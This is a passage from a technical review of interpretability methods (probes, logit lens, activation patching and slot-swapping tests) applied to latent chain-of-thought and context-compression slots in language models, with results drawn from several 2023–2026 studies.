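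All the slots of one input, and any paraphrases of that input, therefore belong in the same fold. Grouping matters just as much when labels differ between slots, as they can when a probe predicts whether each memory block leads to a correct answer, although leakage may then lower the score. Sometimes grouping makes little difference, but the only way to know is to run the grouped version. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouping all variants of a problem changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 across five models.

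Any regression on confounds should also be fitted only to the training folds. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, a study of brain scans, found that this predicted accuracy on new data better than fitting the regression to the whole dataset. Confidence intervals should also use the same grouping by question. If a question's eight slots carry the same information, 1,000 questions provide 1,000 independent observations, not 8,000, and treating the slots as independent makes the interval almost three times too narrow.

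### New sources and a baseline from the question

Even with grouped folds, a probe still needs to be tested on new sources. For example, a probe trained on memory blocks for GSM8K questions should also be tested on maths problems that other people wrote in a different style.

A high score on new data still needs to be compared with a baseline. Yen trained a probe to detect conflicts between a text and what a model remembers, then applied it to biographies with an altered year. At the last layer, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.98 at separating claims in which the model had restored the true year from claims that copied the false one. Random directions in the same space mostly scored between 0.09 and 0.91. Since many random directions also separated the two groups well, the 0.98 is less remarkable than it looks. At most other layers, the probe did no better than random directions.

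For slots, the most useful baseline is still a probe on the last token of the question, with the same folds. A second baseline can use another model's hidden states for the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer correctly from either its own states or those of other models. In maths, the other models' states worked about as well, even on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions where only one model was right, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5%. A probe that predicts correctness from a maths model's slots could therefore succeed without any information specific to that model.

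### Predicting the slot number

A probe can use the slot effect alone to identify which slot a hidden state came from, even if all the slots hold the same information about the question.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* describes an intervention that replaces each latent token with the average token for that position, taken over many inputs. The averages still differ by position, so a probe could identify the position from them, but they contain nothing about the particular question. On two logic datasets the averages seemed to be enough for the model, while on maths problems the original tokens carried useful information that the averages lacked.

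Subtracting each slot's average from its states gives all the slots the same mean. A linear probe for slot number then falls to about chance whether or not the slots hold different information, as the probe for reasoning types did after residualising, so the subtraction does not make slot number a better test. Comparing what separate probes can read about the question from each slot is still the better test.

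## Latent thoughts in modular arithmetic: readable in six slots, needed in the first few

Probing each slot separately shows where a value can be read, but not which slots the model relies on. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, measured both in a small model that computes with six latent tokens. They could read an intermediate result in all six. When they gave the model a wrong input and then restored one slot at a time, only restoring the first or second brought back the right answer. A third test showed that the model could also get the result from the third and fourth slots. These findings are compatible if the slots hold copies of one value and earlier slots pass it on to later ones.

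### A chain of multiplications

In Liang and Pan's task, the model receives numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each from 1 to 49, and has to compute

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 7, 12 and 9, the calculation is

s₂ = 7 × 12 + 1 = 85, which leaves 35

s₃ = 35 × 9 + 1 = 316, which leaves 16

so the correct answer is 16. The model needs s₂ to get there but never writes it down. Because each problem has only one correct value of s₂, the experimenters know exactly what to look for in the slots.

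They trained the model with CODI, which teaches one network to answer as both a teacher and a student. The teacher writes out every intermediate value. The student generates six latent tokens between a start marker and an end marker, then answers after an answer marker. Training also pulls the student's hidden state at the answer marker towards the teacher's. The network is a small GPT-2-style transformer with three layers, two attention heads per layer and 256 numbers in each hidden state. It makes each latent token from the final hidden state at the previous position, so the first comes from the start marker.

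### Reading s₂ with the logit lens and a probe

The logit lens applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer or position:

p = softmax(W · LN(h) + b)

Here h is the hidden state, LN is the model's final normalisation, and W and b are the weights that normally turn the last hidden state into scores for the next token. The result is the distribution the model would give if it answered from that state. The logit lens has no weights to train, so unlike a probe it cannot memorise labels. But it only detects information stored in the format the model uses for output, so a low probability may just mean that the information is stored in a different format.

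The average probability of the correct value of s₂ ranged from 0.359 to 0.709 across the six latent positions, compared with 0.02 for a uniform guess. A linear probe decoded s₂ with close to 100% accuracy at all six. It could also decode s₂ at the start marker, from the second layer onwards.

A linear probe cannot reliably multiply two numbers modulo 50, so it could not reach such a score if the state only stored x₁ and x₂ separately. The model must therefore have done the multiplication already. Liang and Pan trained the probes only on problems the model had solved, at most about 3,200 of them, and report no control with random labels. A suitable control would assign a random value to each pair of x₁ and x₂. Memorisation is unlikely, though, because the logit lens also finds s₂.

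The probe largely failed to read the last input, x₃, from the latent tokens, but decoded it with almost 100% accuracy at the end marker and about 85% at the answer marker. The latent tokens come after x₃ and could have attended to it, but several attention heads link the answer marker directly to x₃ instead. The model seems to compute s₂ in the slots and retrieve x₃ separately at the end.

### Patching the slots and blocking attention to them

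For the example above, activation patching works like this:

1. Run the model on 7, 12, 9 and save its hidden states. The answer is 16.
2. Change one input and run the model again. Liang and Pan doubled the input modulo 50, which turns 12 into 24. Now s₂ is 19 and the answer is 22.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
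4. Check whether the answer returns to 16.

They report the recovery as

(patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

with the original answer counted as correct throughout. The corrupted accuracy isn't zero, because doubling x₂ leaves the answer unchanged whenever x₁ · x₂ · x₃ is divisible by 50. That happens in about 11% of random problems.

In a separate experiment, Liang and Pan stopped the answer marker from attending to the start marker, the latent tokens and the end marker. Accuracy on problems the model had solved fell from 100% to 3.8%, even though the answer marker could still attend to the inputs. They then reopened one position at a time. The table shows these results alongside those from the probe and from patching after a change in x₂.

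| Position | Can a probe read s₂? | Recovery from patching | Accuracy with only this position open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Yes, from layer 2 | 100% | 4.9% |
| Latent token 1 | Yes | about 80% | 87% |
| Latent token 2 | Yes | about 70% | 97% |
| Latent token 3 | Yes | 0% | 94% |
| Latent token 4 | Yes | 0% | 80% |
| Latent token 5 | Yes | 0% | 47% |
| Latent token 6 | Yes | 0% | 28% |

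When x₃ was the corrupted input, patching the latent tokens recovered nothing, which fits the separate route for x₃. Patching the answer marker after the second layer recovered 100%, but this is weaker evidence because that state may already contain most of the answer.

### Why patching misses the third and fourth tokens

Patching a late slot puts one correct value beside several wrong ones. In the blocking experiment, no slot holds a wrong value, but most slots are inaccessible. A slot can therefore fail the patching test and pass the blocking test.

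An invented example reproduces the pattern. Suppose each latent token copies s₂ from the one before it, and the answer marker reads the first four with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15, then uses the value with the most total weight. In the corrupted run, all four hold 19. Patching the first token changes it to 35, and the other three copy the new value, so 35 has all the weight. Patching the second gives 35 a weight of 0.7, still a majority. Patching the third gives it only 0.4 and patching the fourth 0.15, so the answer stays wrong. But if the answer marker can attend to only one of the four, any of them supplies the correct value.

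The start marker shows the reverse pattern. Patching it recovers everything because its final state becomes the first latent token, so a correction there reaches the whole chain. But the answer marker gets almost nothing from it directly, probably because s₂ appears at the start marker only after the second layer, so only one later layer of attention could read it there.

Zero recovery from patching one late slot is thus weak evidence that the model ignores that slot. The fifth and sixth tokens are a better example of information that is readable but little used, since they supply s₂ poorly even when the competing sources are blocked. Their figures may still be somewhat too low, because blocking forces the attention heads to distribute their weight in ways they never did in training. Swapping in states from a different problem showed a similar decline. The share of answers that followed the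 other problem fell from 90% for swaps at the start marker to 0.5% for swaps at the fifth token.

Patching several slots together would test this explanation more directly. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) did this on school maths with GPT-2 models, some trained with CODI and others with Coconut, an earlier method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent tokens during training. Patching a single latent token recovered only a little of the original output. Patching all the latent tokens at once recovered more than any other choice of positions, even though the rest of the input was still corrupted. Overlapping copies would produce this result, but so would slots that each hold a different part of the calculation.

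### Longer chains

With three updates instead of two, the slots usually show two intermediate values, s₂ early and s₃ near the end marker. In some training runs, only s₃ appears.

With four or more updates, the step-by-step record disappears. Liang and Pan tested chains of up to 31 updates and could usually read only the last intermediate value before the answer, or sometimes the last two. With five updates, for example, s₄ was readable in the early latent tokens and s₅ towards the end. Patching could still partly repair a change to an earlier input, and it worked better for inputs closer to the end of the chain.

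On the longest chains, the pattern stayed much the same with one to 20 latent tokens and two to seven layers. Training mattered more than the number of tokens or layers. The late value remained readable when Liang and Pan removed the loss that matches the student to the teacher, but not when they also stopped training the teacher to write out the steps.

### Prime moduli

Liang and Pan attribute the loss of early values to how much information the task itself discards. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 gives the same result for 3, 8, 13 and seven other numbers, so the answer no longer depends on which of them came before that step. In general, multiplying by x merges d states into one, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and the modulus. Only 20 of the 49 possible inputs merge no states modulo 50, so the answer often depends mainly on the last few inputs. Modulo a prime, no step merges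 states, so every input continues to affect the answer.

They compared ten moduli on sequences of up to 32 inputs:

| Modulus | Factors | CODI | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 16 × 3 | 91.1% | 100% |
| 45 | 9 × 5 | 67.1% | 100% |
| 42 | 2 × 3 × 7 | 66.4% | 100% |
| 50 | 2 × 25 | 44.0% | 100% |
| 44 | 4 × 11 | 34.2% | 97.3% |
| 49 | 7 × 7 | 20.0% | 100% |
| 46 | 2 × 23 | 16.7% | 93.6% |
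| 41 | prime | 8.7% | 100% |
| 43 | prime | 8.6% | 28.7% |
| 47 | prime | 8.3% | 90.9% |

Accuracy is lowest for the three primes, where even the last intermediate value stops being readable. It is not much higher for 46 and 49, which are not prime, and the factors suggest why. Modulo 46, an even input merges states in pairs, but only 23, one of the 45 possible inputs, erases the information in the remainder modulo 23. Modulo 48, a few even inputs and one multiple of 3 are enough to erase everything that came before. This supports the idea that CODI does better when earlier inputs soon stop affecting the result.

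Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because with modulus 41 the step-by-step pattern failed even for two updates, which leave little to remember. Multiplication modulo a prime may be harder to learn from the 2,500 examples per sequence length that the model received. In a second task, Liang and Pan replaced multiplication with a fixed set of eight lookup tables over 50 states. When no table merged states, the model still formed the intermediate values for two to four updates, but not for seven or nine. They conclude that the number of steps at which the pattern fails depends on how difficult the task is relative to the model and its training.

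### CODI and Coconut on school maths

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, trained larger CODI and Coconut models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found what they consider faithful, compressed versions of written reasoning steps. For 1,000 GSM8K problems, they averaged the latent tokens that roughly corresponded to each written step and compared the result with the hidden state at the end of that step. The two sets had a high CKA, and a linear map from latent to written states raised their cosine similarity by 0.61. The top logit-lens token matched the written step 38% of the time.

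The first two measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. Chang and colleagues computed CKA on only 64 steps at a time, so the upward bias described earlier may have inflated the score, and it needs a shuffled baseline. Using no map is also an easy comparison to beat. Latent and written states occupy different regions, so even a map that always returned the average written state would probably improve the cosine.

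Their own interventions suggest that the model uses the latent tokens less than the word "faithful" implies. Removing all the latent tokens changed 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with those from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95% when written reasoning was swapped in the same way. Small edits designed to make the correct answer more likely changed up to 24.1%. These edits show that the output is sensitive to the latent tokens, but not that the model was using what they originally contained.

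*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* looked for complete solutions in the latent tokens of four smaller models, CODI and Coconut versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers used the logit lens to get the ten most probable tokens at each position, then searched these for all the numbers in a known solution, requiring each result to appear after the numbers it depends on. They found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems and 24% to 36% of wrongly answered ones. They found solutions to unrelated problems in only 2% to 8% of cases, even with five tries per problem. The 65% to 93% range counts numbers given in the question as already found. Without that allowance, three of the models drop to between 8% and 17%, so their slots mostly hold intermediate results.

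The same study then changed a number in the question and checked whether the value in the slot changed as the proposed calculation predicted. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, every step of a solution passed all three such checks in 67% of correctly answered problems. The study states that this evidence is correlational. A new question changes every hidden state in the model, so the check shows that a slot tracks a value, but the answer might still come from elsewhere.

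Replacing the tokens with average tokens, as described earlier, lowered these four models' accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 percentage points on maths, but by at most 0.1 points on the two logic datasets. When Aswal and colleagues removed the tokens altogether, accuracy on maths dropped from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI and from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut. CODI's accuracy stayed at 80.0% on a task about following links in a graph.

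The method of removal affects the result. For the GPT-2 version of CODI, replacing the latent tokens with average ones lowers accuracy about twice as much as removing them entirely. The two figures come from separately trained models, but a likely reason for the difference is that the model can answer directly when there are no latent tokens, whereas average tokens give it misleading input.

Aswal and colleagues also trained a control model whose slots contain fixed learned tokens instead of hidden states fed back from the previous position. The logit lens decoded correct intermediate results from its slots more often overall than from CODI's, although the control's accuracy on maths was only 26.4%. Readable intermediate results are therefore not evidence that CODI works because it feeds hidden states back.

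Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one latent token at a time to zero in CODI and Coconut models with six latent tokens. This changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models on GSM8K, but mostly fewer than 10% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. The effect varied between slots and was often largest in the middle ones. Zero is an unusual input, but other replacements, including the average token, gave similar patterns in the model where the team compared them. If the slots hold overlapping information, as they seem to in Liang and Pan's model, removing one at a time will understate how much the model depends on them together.

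Li and colleagues also measured how much changing one step altered the answer the model would give if it stopped at a later step. In written reasoning, most of the effect was on the next step. Among latent tokens, the effect often skipped several steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early token to the last. The order of the slots is therefore a poor guide to the order in which the model uses them.

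On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the information readable from the hidden states differed in another way from what the model's output expressed. For questions on which repeated runs gave both answers, the output strongly favoured one answer from the early latent tokens on, but a readout from the hidden states found considerable support for both until the last token.

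## Swapping slot contents between inputs

In a swap test, the experimenter takes the slot states from a run on one input, the donor, and inserts them into a run on another input, the recipient. If the model relies on the input-specific information in its slots, its answer should move towards the donor's. Liang and Pan saw this when they swapped the early slots of an arithmetic model. In larger models, swaps have mostly had little effect on accuracy. But those models could usually still attend to the recipient's question or image, so they may not have needed the slots, even if the slots held input-specific information.

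### What a swap changes

Replacing a slot's state with the donor's state for the same slot changes only the input effect and the interaction from the earlier decomposition. The mean and the slot effect stay the same, so the new state is typical for that slot. Zeros and random noise usually remove the mean and the slot effect too, so accuracy may fall only because the state is unusual, as when values close to zero made Mirage repeat itself. Using a real donor state reduces this risk and, unlike using noise, lets us predict which wrong answer the model should give.

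Experimenters need to record both how often the answer changes and how often it becomes the donor's. When Liang and Pan swapped the second latent token, 91.0% of answers changed, but only 71.5% became the donor's.

Xiao and colleagues included two controls in their swaps between edited images. In a self-swap, they put a run's own states back into it. This should change nothing, so any change comes from the procedure. Swapping in states from an unrelated image shows how much any foreign state disrupts the answer. They measured transfer as

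(frequency of the donor's answer after the swap) − (frequency after a self-swap)

The donor and recipient had the same question, so the donor's answer was always a possible answer for the recipient too.

### Coconut's latent tokens on MMLU

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained four models with Coconut, using five latent tokens. They swapped these tokens between 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using one random permutation to pair the questions. For comparison, they swapped written reasoning steps in the same way.

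| Model | Swapped content | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Latent tokens | 60.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| | Written steps | 62.8% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent tokens | 39.7% | 40.6% | 7.8% |
| | Written steps | 75.2% | 25.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Latent tokens | 71.3% | 69.9% | 11.4% |
| | Written steps | 75.2% | 37.3% | 62.3% |
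| Falcon 3 7B | Latent tokens | 74.4% | 71.0% | 23.1% |
| | Written steps | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.9% |

They conclude that the latent tokens have very little influence on the answers. Llama 2's figure of 75.2% may be a copying error, since it is identical to Qwen's and almost twice Llama 2's own accuracy with latent tokens.

If the four letters are equally common, two unrelated answers differ 75% of the time, which gives an upper reference point for the rates of changed answers. Swapping the written steps in Llama 2 and Falcon changed very close to 75% of answers and left accuracy near 25%, as expected if the swapped text alone determined the letter. The 17.9% rate is about a quarter of the upper reference point.

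The lower reference point is the rate at which answers change when no new content is swapped in. It should be zero if the model always chooses the most probable token and the experimenter reads its answers consistently. But the Coconut models often ignored the required answer format, so Zhang and Tang's team used GPT-4o to work out which option each output meant. Some of the answer changes may come from this step, and the team reports no self-swap or repeated run that would measure them.

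Accuracy in Llama 3 stayed level even though 179 answers changed. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, and each had changed to a random other option, accuracy would have fallen by about 8.6 points. The changes must therefore have been concentrated on questions that the model got wrong or guessed on. In Falcon, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, or 34 questions. If its 231 changes had been equally likely to help and to hurt, the net change would have had a standard deviation of at most 15 questions, so the loss is probably not due to chance.

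The results of these swaps may also not generalise to other tasks. The models had learned to use latent tokens on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, and Viveiros and colleagues point out that questions about world knowledge are a different kind of task. The answer format may matter too. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, trained one Coconut model on GSM8K problems with open answers and another on the same problems with two options. At the end of training, replacing all the latent tokens with noise changed 87% of the open answers but only 10% of the two-option ones. With two options, unrelated answers agree half the time, but this effect is too small to explain the gap. As with noise, sensitivity to swaps between questions rose during training for open answers and fell for two options. The two models were trained separately, so format may not be the only cause.

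### Four tests of visual memory

A swap also reveals little if the slots are nearly identical across inputs, because the donor's state is then almost the same as the one it replaces. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues built MVH, a model whose slots should be more informative. They trained half of the slots to match averages over the whole image and its regions, and the other half to match the parts most relevant to the question. The average cosine similarity between slots for different inputs was 0.68 in MVH, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 in ILVR and Monet. MVH was also the most accurate of the latent visual models they compared, which made it a favourable case for the idea that slots store visual evidence.

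Guo and colleagues tested two training stages each of MVH, ILVR and Monet on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Replacing the slot contents with zeros, noise or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. By comparison, first-stage MVH lost 58.5 points when they set the boundary markers to zero, which sent it into an endless loop of latent tokens. The 2.7-point change occurred in first-stage Monet, where it is not negligible. Their other figures imply that removing latent tokens from this model altogether lowers its accuracy by 5.7 points, so slot contents may account for almost half of the benefit of latent tokens.

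In the second test, they blanked the image and inserted slot states that first-stage MVH had produced with the image in view. On a subset of V\*, accuracy was 0.845 with the image, 0.228 without it, and 0.276 with the inserted states. The share of the gap recovered is

(0.276 − 0.228) / (0.845 − 0.228) = 0.078

or 7.8%. In whole questions, the model got 16 of 58 right instead of 13 of 57. The 95% interval for the recovered share runs from −15.2% to 28.6%, and Guo and colleagues treat the result as supporting evidence only because the sample is so small.

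The third test swapped slot states between inputs. The researchers made every prompt end with the same arrangement of markers and slots, saved the slot states at one layer, and inserted them at that layer of another run. Self-swaps, which reinsert a prompt's own states, changed accuracy by at most one question in 57. Swapping at a single layer is only a partial replacement, because later tokens can still attend to the recipient's own slot states in the layers below. At layer 27, the highest tested, hardly any attention computation remains that could use the new states.

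After swaps, the models gave the donor's answer in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases. Guo and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 25%, which would apply to a model that answers at random. These models still had their own image and were right about two thirds of the time, and a right answer cannot match the donor's answer when the donor's is different. If a is the share of right answers and the errors fall evenly on the other three letters, the donor's letter appears by accident at a rate of (1 − a)/3.

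| Model | Donor's answer after a swap (95% interval) | Expected from ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|
| MVH, first stage | 7.7% (4.9–10.8) | 10.7% |
| MVH, second stage | 9.2% (6.1–12.7) | 10.1% |
| ILVR, first stage | 5.7% (3.1–8.8) | 11.1% |
| ILVR, second stage | 5.3% (2.8–8.3) | 11.0% |
| Monet, first stage | 11.0% (7.4–14.9) | 11.2% |
| Monet, second stage | 12.7% (8.8–16.7) | 10.8% |

The estimates in the last column are rough, because errors are not spread evenly across the letters and some questions have more or fewer than four options. Still, they suggest that the donor's answer was no more common than it would have been without a swap. For second-stage Monet, the interval does not rule out an increase of about six points, roughly what Xiao and colleagues measured in LVR. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), which swaps stored image representations, does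 not need such an estimate because it subtracts the rate at which the donor's answer appears without a swap on the same images.

The donor's answer letter is also a poor indicator of visual memory. Suppose the donor's question asks for the colour of a car, and the answer is B, red. The donor's slots may encode red without encoding B. Inserting them into a run where the question is about a dog's location gives the model no reason to answer B. The swaps Guo and colleagues made between different questions about the same image have the same weakness. Keeping the question fixed and changing the image, as Xiao and colleagues did, is a better test of visual content.

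For the last test, Guo and colleagues took the questions that each model answered correctly with latent tokens but not without them. They removed the latent slots but kept the two boundary markers around them. MVH and ILVR still solved 78% to 100% of these questions, depending on the stage and benchmark. First-stage Monet solved 45% to 90%. For second-stage Monet, some of the sets contained only two questions.

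So MVH and ILVR mostly did not need the slots to solve these questions. For second-stage MVH, though, these questions do not raise overall accuracy. Guo and colleagues' figures imply that removing its latent tokens barely changes average accuracy, so the model must solve about as many questions only without the tokens as only with them. Some answers probably changed just because the prompt did, and another change to the prompt could restore some of them.

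### When the recipient keeps its own input

A swap may have no effect because the slots hold nothing relevant, because the model ignores them, or because it can get the same information elsewhere. Jin and colleagues faced this ambiguity on ProsQA, a task about following links in a graph. They swapped Coconut's latent states between two versions of a problem that differed by one sentence, a difference that reversed the correct answer. Replacing all the latent states changed two of 2,430 answers.

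The swaps may have changed so few answers partly because the model often gave both versions the same answer, leaving no different answer to transfer. But it answered both versions correctly in 413 of the 1,215 comparisons, which gives 826 swaps between runs with different answers. Two changes would be very few even among those. Jin and colleagues leave open what the states contain, because the run that receives the swapped states keeps its own question and can work out the answer another way.

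Lu, Li and Bian (2026), in *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, found a similar result in LatentChem, a chemistry model that generates ten latent vectors before it answers. On six tasks that involve improving a molecule, the model scored 94.5% to 103.3% of its original score when its vectors were replaced with those from another molecule, the donor. In 600 such runs, it never returned the donor or the donor's improved version. When the task was to describe a molecule, only 16.5% of the descriptions stayed identical after the swap, but the average score hardly changed. A small disturbance can change a word at many points in a long text, so a high rate of changed outputs doesn't necessarily mean that information moved from one input to the other.

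Removing the vectors had a larger effect, lowering the score for descriptions from 0.156 to 0.061, largely because the model moved chemical details out of its final answer and into numbered steps that the metric does not cover. Lu and colleagues prevented the fall by using one fixed set of vectors, averaged over 40 other molecules, which kept 96.7% to 101.6% of the score across all seven tasks. They compare the latent vectors to a soft prompt, a set of vectors that is the same for every input and steers how the model answers.

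LatentChem also uses its latent vectors to update a separate representation of the molecule. The swaps left that representation unchanged, so it could have carried information from the original vectors to the answer. To check, Lu and colleagues combined the fixed vectors with the representation from before the updates. Descriptions scored 0.153, compared with 0.148 when the model used its own vectors with the same early representation. This makes the updated representation an unlikely explanation for the description results, but Lu and colleagues still cannot tell whether the model ignores the molecular information in its vectors or whether that information is redundant.

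*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) introduces CVRR, a model that updates the hidden states of the question several times while rereading the image. It then discards the image, so only the final states carry visual information to the answer. Replacing them with states from an example with a different answer reduced accuracy on V\* from 81.2% to 14.0%.

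They also swapped states between pairs of images that share a question but have opposite answers, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. The question and the remaining text states are the same in both runs, so the swap reproduces the donor's run. An answer that is right for one image is wrong for the other, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. The test confirms that no other visual route is left, but its design made this result almost certain.

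Surprisingly, restoring the image route raised accuracy after the V\* swap only from 14.0% to 17.4%. CVRR had learned to answer from the states that were swapped, and it continued to do so when the image was available again. A swap can therefore reduce accuracy even when the model has access to the image, depending largely on which route the model learned to use.

Park and colleagues also retrained LVR, Monet and four other latent models without the image route. None scored above 39.8% on V\*, close to the 37.2% that a version of CVRR scored without any visual information. These methods did not learn to put enough visual information into their slots even when the answer depended on it. This doesn't show what the original slots held, because retraining changed them.

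### Silenced latents and dummy tokens

In *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue that latent tokens can contain useful information that the model has learned to disregard. During training, the latent tokens became more similar to the relevant parts of the image, but the model's accuracy fluctuated. When the team gave the tokens to the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from before this training, its accuracy rose steadily with tokens from later checkpoints. They call the tokens "silenced" and think that training on answers favours a shortcut in which the model uses the image directly and bypasses the tokens.

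This experiment would be stronger if it also gave the original model latent tokens from a different image. Later checkpoints may produce vectors that contain more information about the image, or vectors that work better as a general prompt, like the fixed set in LatentChem. Swapping the tokens would distinguish between these possibilities.

Zhang and Tao's team used swaps to test their remedy, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and optimises the latent tokens separately for each question. Swapping LVR's ordinary tokens changed accuracy on the benchmarks Hull-Bench and MMVP by +0.42 and −0.34 points, while swapping the optimised tokens changed it by −5.26 and −7.00. Removing the optimised tokens lowered accuracy by 1.90 and 4.33 points, the method's whole gain over the original model, so tokens from another example were worse than none. The answers clearly depended on the optimised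 tokens, but LVR does not generate those tokens itself, so the result is only indirect evidence that LVR's own tokens held unused information.

Viveiros and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the training data. They gave four models ideal latent tokens, computed from the part of the image needed for the answer. On VisCoT, this raised LVR's accuracy from 73% to 77%, but LVR scored 78% when it skipped the latent tokens. This could mean either that trained models ignore good tokens or that the tokens add no information beyond the image. A second comparison supports the second explanation, because LanteRn scored 79% when trained and tested with ideal tokens, the same as a version trained with meaningless placeholders.

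Placeholders could not replace the latent tokens in the two cases described earlier where LanteRn did depend on them, the rotation puzzles and the images with a hidden region. Versions trained with placeholders scored 34% on the puzzles, 52 points less than with ideal tokens, and 59% on the images, 16 points less.

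## Compression slots that must carry the text

In most of the swap experiments, the model could still attend to the original question or image, so it had little need of its slots. In context compression, a compressor encodes a long text into a few slots, and the model must work from them without seeing the text. Developers do this to save memory and computation, but it is also a useful test, because anything the model gets right about the text, beyond what it could guess, must have come through the slots.

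### Gist tokens and the attention mask

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, compress instructions such as "Translate this to French". Their method works as follows:

1. Insert k copies of a new gist token between the instruction and the input it applies to, such as "The cat".
2. Change the attention mask so that positions after the gist tokens cannot attend to the instruction. They can attend to the gist tokens, which can attend to the instruction.
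3. Fine-tune the model on ordinary examples of instructions and answers. There is no separate loss for compression.
4. To use the model, run it on the instruction once, keep what it computed at the gist positions and discard the rest.

If the instruction occupies positions 1 to m, position i can attend to position j when

j ≤ i, unless i > m + k and j ≤ m

The first condition is the usual one for a language model, and the exception stops positions after the gist tokens from attending to the instruction. They can attend to the gist tokens at every layer, so each slot consists of vectors from every layer rather than a single hidden state.

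One gist token worked about as well as two, five or ten, and ten sometimes did worse. The training instructions averaged only about 20 tokens, so one gist token may have been enough to hold them.

### ICAE and its frozen decoder

Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, use one version of Llama as an encoder to write the slots and another as a decoder to read them. The encoder has a small set of extra trainable weights, while the decoder is the original model with its weights frozen.

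1. The encoder reads a text of up to 512 tokens followed by 128 memory tokens. Its final-layer outputs at the memory tokens are the slots.
2. The decoder receives the slots and a marker that asks for the original text, which it has to reproduce token by token.
3. The training signal passes back through the decoder but changes only the encoder and the memory tokens' starting vectors.
4. The encoder also learns from examples in which the decoder must continue the text, and later from 240,000 examples in which it must respond to a prompt about the text.

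The frozen decoder cannot adapt to the encoder, so the encoder has to produce slots that an ordinary language model can use.

Reconstructions of 512-token texts had a BLEU score of 99.3, where 100 means a perfect match in wording. Some of the errors were paraphrases, such as "The experimental evidence proves" for "The results prove". When Ge and colleagues replaced every token with the next one in the vocabulary list, which turns the text into nonsense, the score fell to 3.5. For random tokens it was 0.2. The slots therefore hold enough for a decoder that already knows the language to rebuild a normal text, but they don't work as a general-purpose store for any sequence of tokens.

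### What hiding the text settles

Let Y be the correct answer to a question Q about the text, Z the slots and Ŷ the model's answer. The model computes Ŷ from Q and Z alone, so by the data-processing inequality

I(Y; Ŷ | Q) ≤ I(Y; Z | Q)

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, combine this with Fano's inequality to show that a compressed memory with too little information must lead to errors. The same inequality can be turned round to give a minimum for what the slots contain. If there are m possible answers and the model is wrong with probability P,

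I(Y; Z | Q) ≥ H(Y | Q) − 1 − P log₂ m

With 1,024 equally likely answers and an error rate of 20%, the slots contain at least 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 bits about the answer. The decoder can also use this information, since it did so to produce its answers.

H(Y | Q) has to be the uncertainty left after accounting for the information already stored in the decoder's weights. If the decoder can answer most questions from its weights alone, the bound is close to zero or negative, and correct answers are no evidence about the slots.

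A compressor that reads the question together with the text, as in *Beyond Compressing Everything* (2026), could work out the answer and put only that in the slots. The answer must still pass through the slots, but answering correctly does not show that they represent the text in general.

Even when the compressor doesn't see the question, a correct answer is evidence only about the facts that question needs. In *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026) point out that a slot may suffice for one question about a passage and fail for another. They trained probes to predict when compression would turn a right answer into a wrong one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several paragraphs, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.65 from the passage's vectors alone and 0.72 when they also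 received the question's vectors.

### Scores without the slots

The necessary control is the model's score with no slots, or with slots from another text. The table compares scores with no text, with slots and with the full text. The first row gives ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer. The second and third rows give F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, and the last row gives the percentage of outputs that contain the correct answer.

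| Method and task | No text | Slots | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist token, new instructions | 31.4 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
| ICAE, SQuAD | 17.2 | 62.5 | 88.4 |
| ICAE, TriviaQA | 52.1 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| xRAG, TriviaQA with 25 passages | 71.9 | 26.9 | 84.4 |

The first row comes from Mu and colleagues' experiments with LLaMA-7B. The gist token recovers (46.6 − 31.4)/(48.1 − 31.4), or 91%, of the instruction's benefit. The control is good because it is a separate model trained without the instructions, so it had the same chance to learn the style of the answers.

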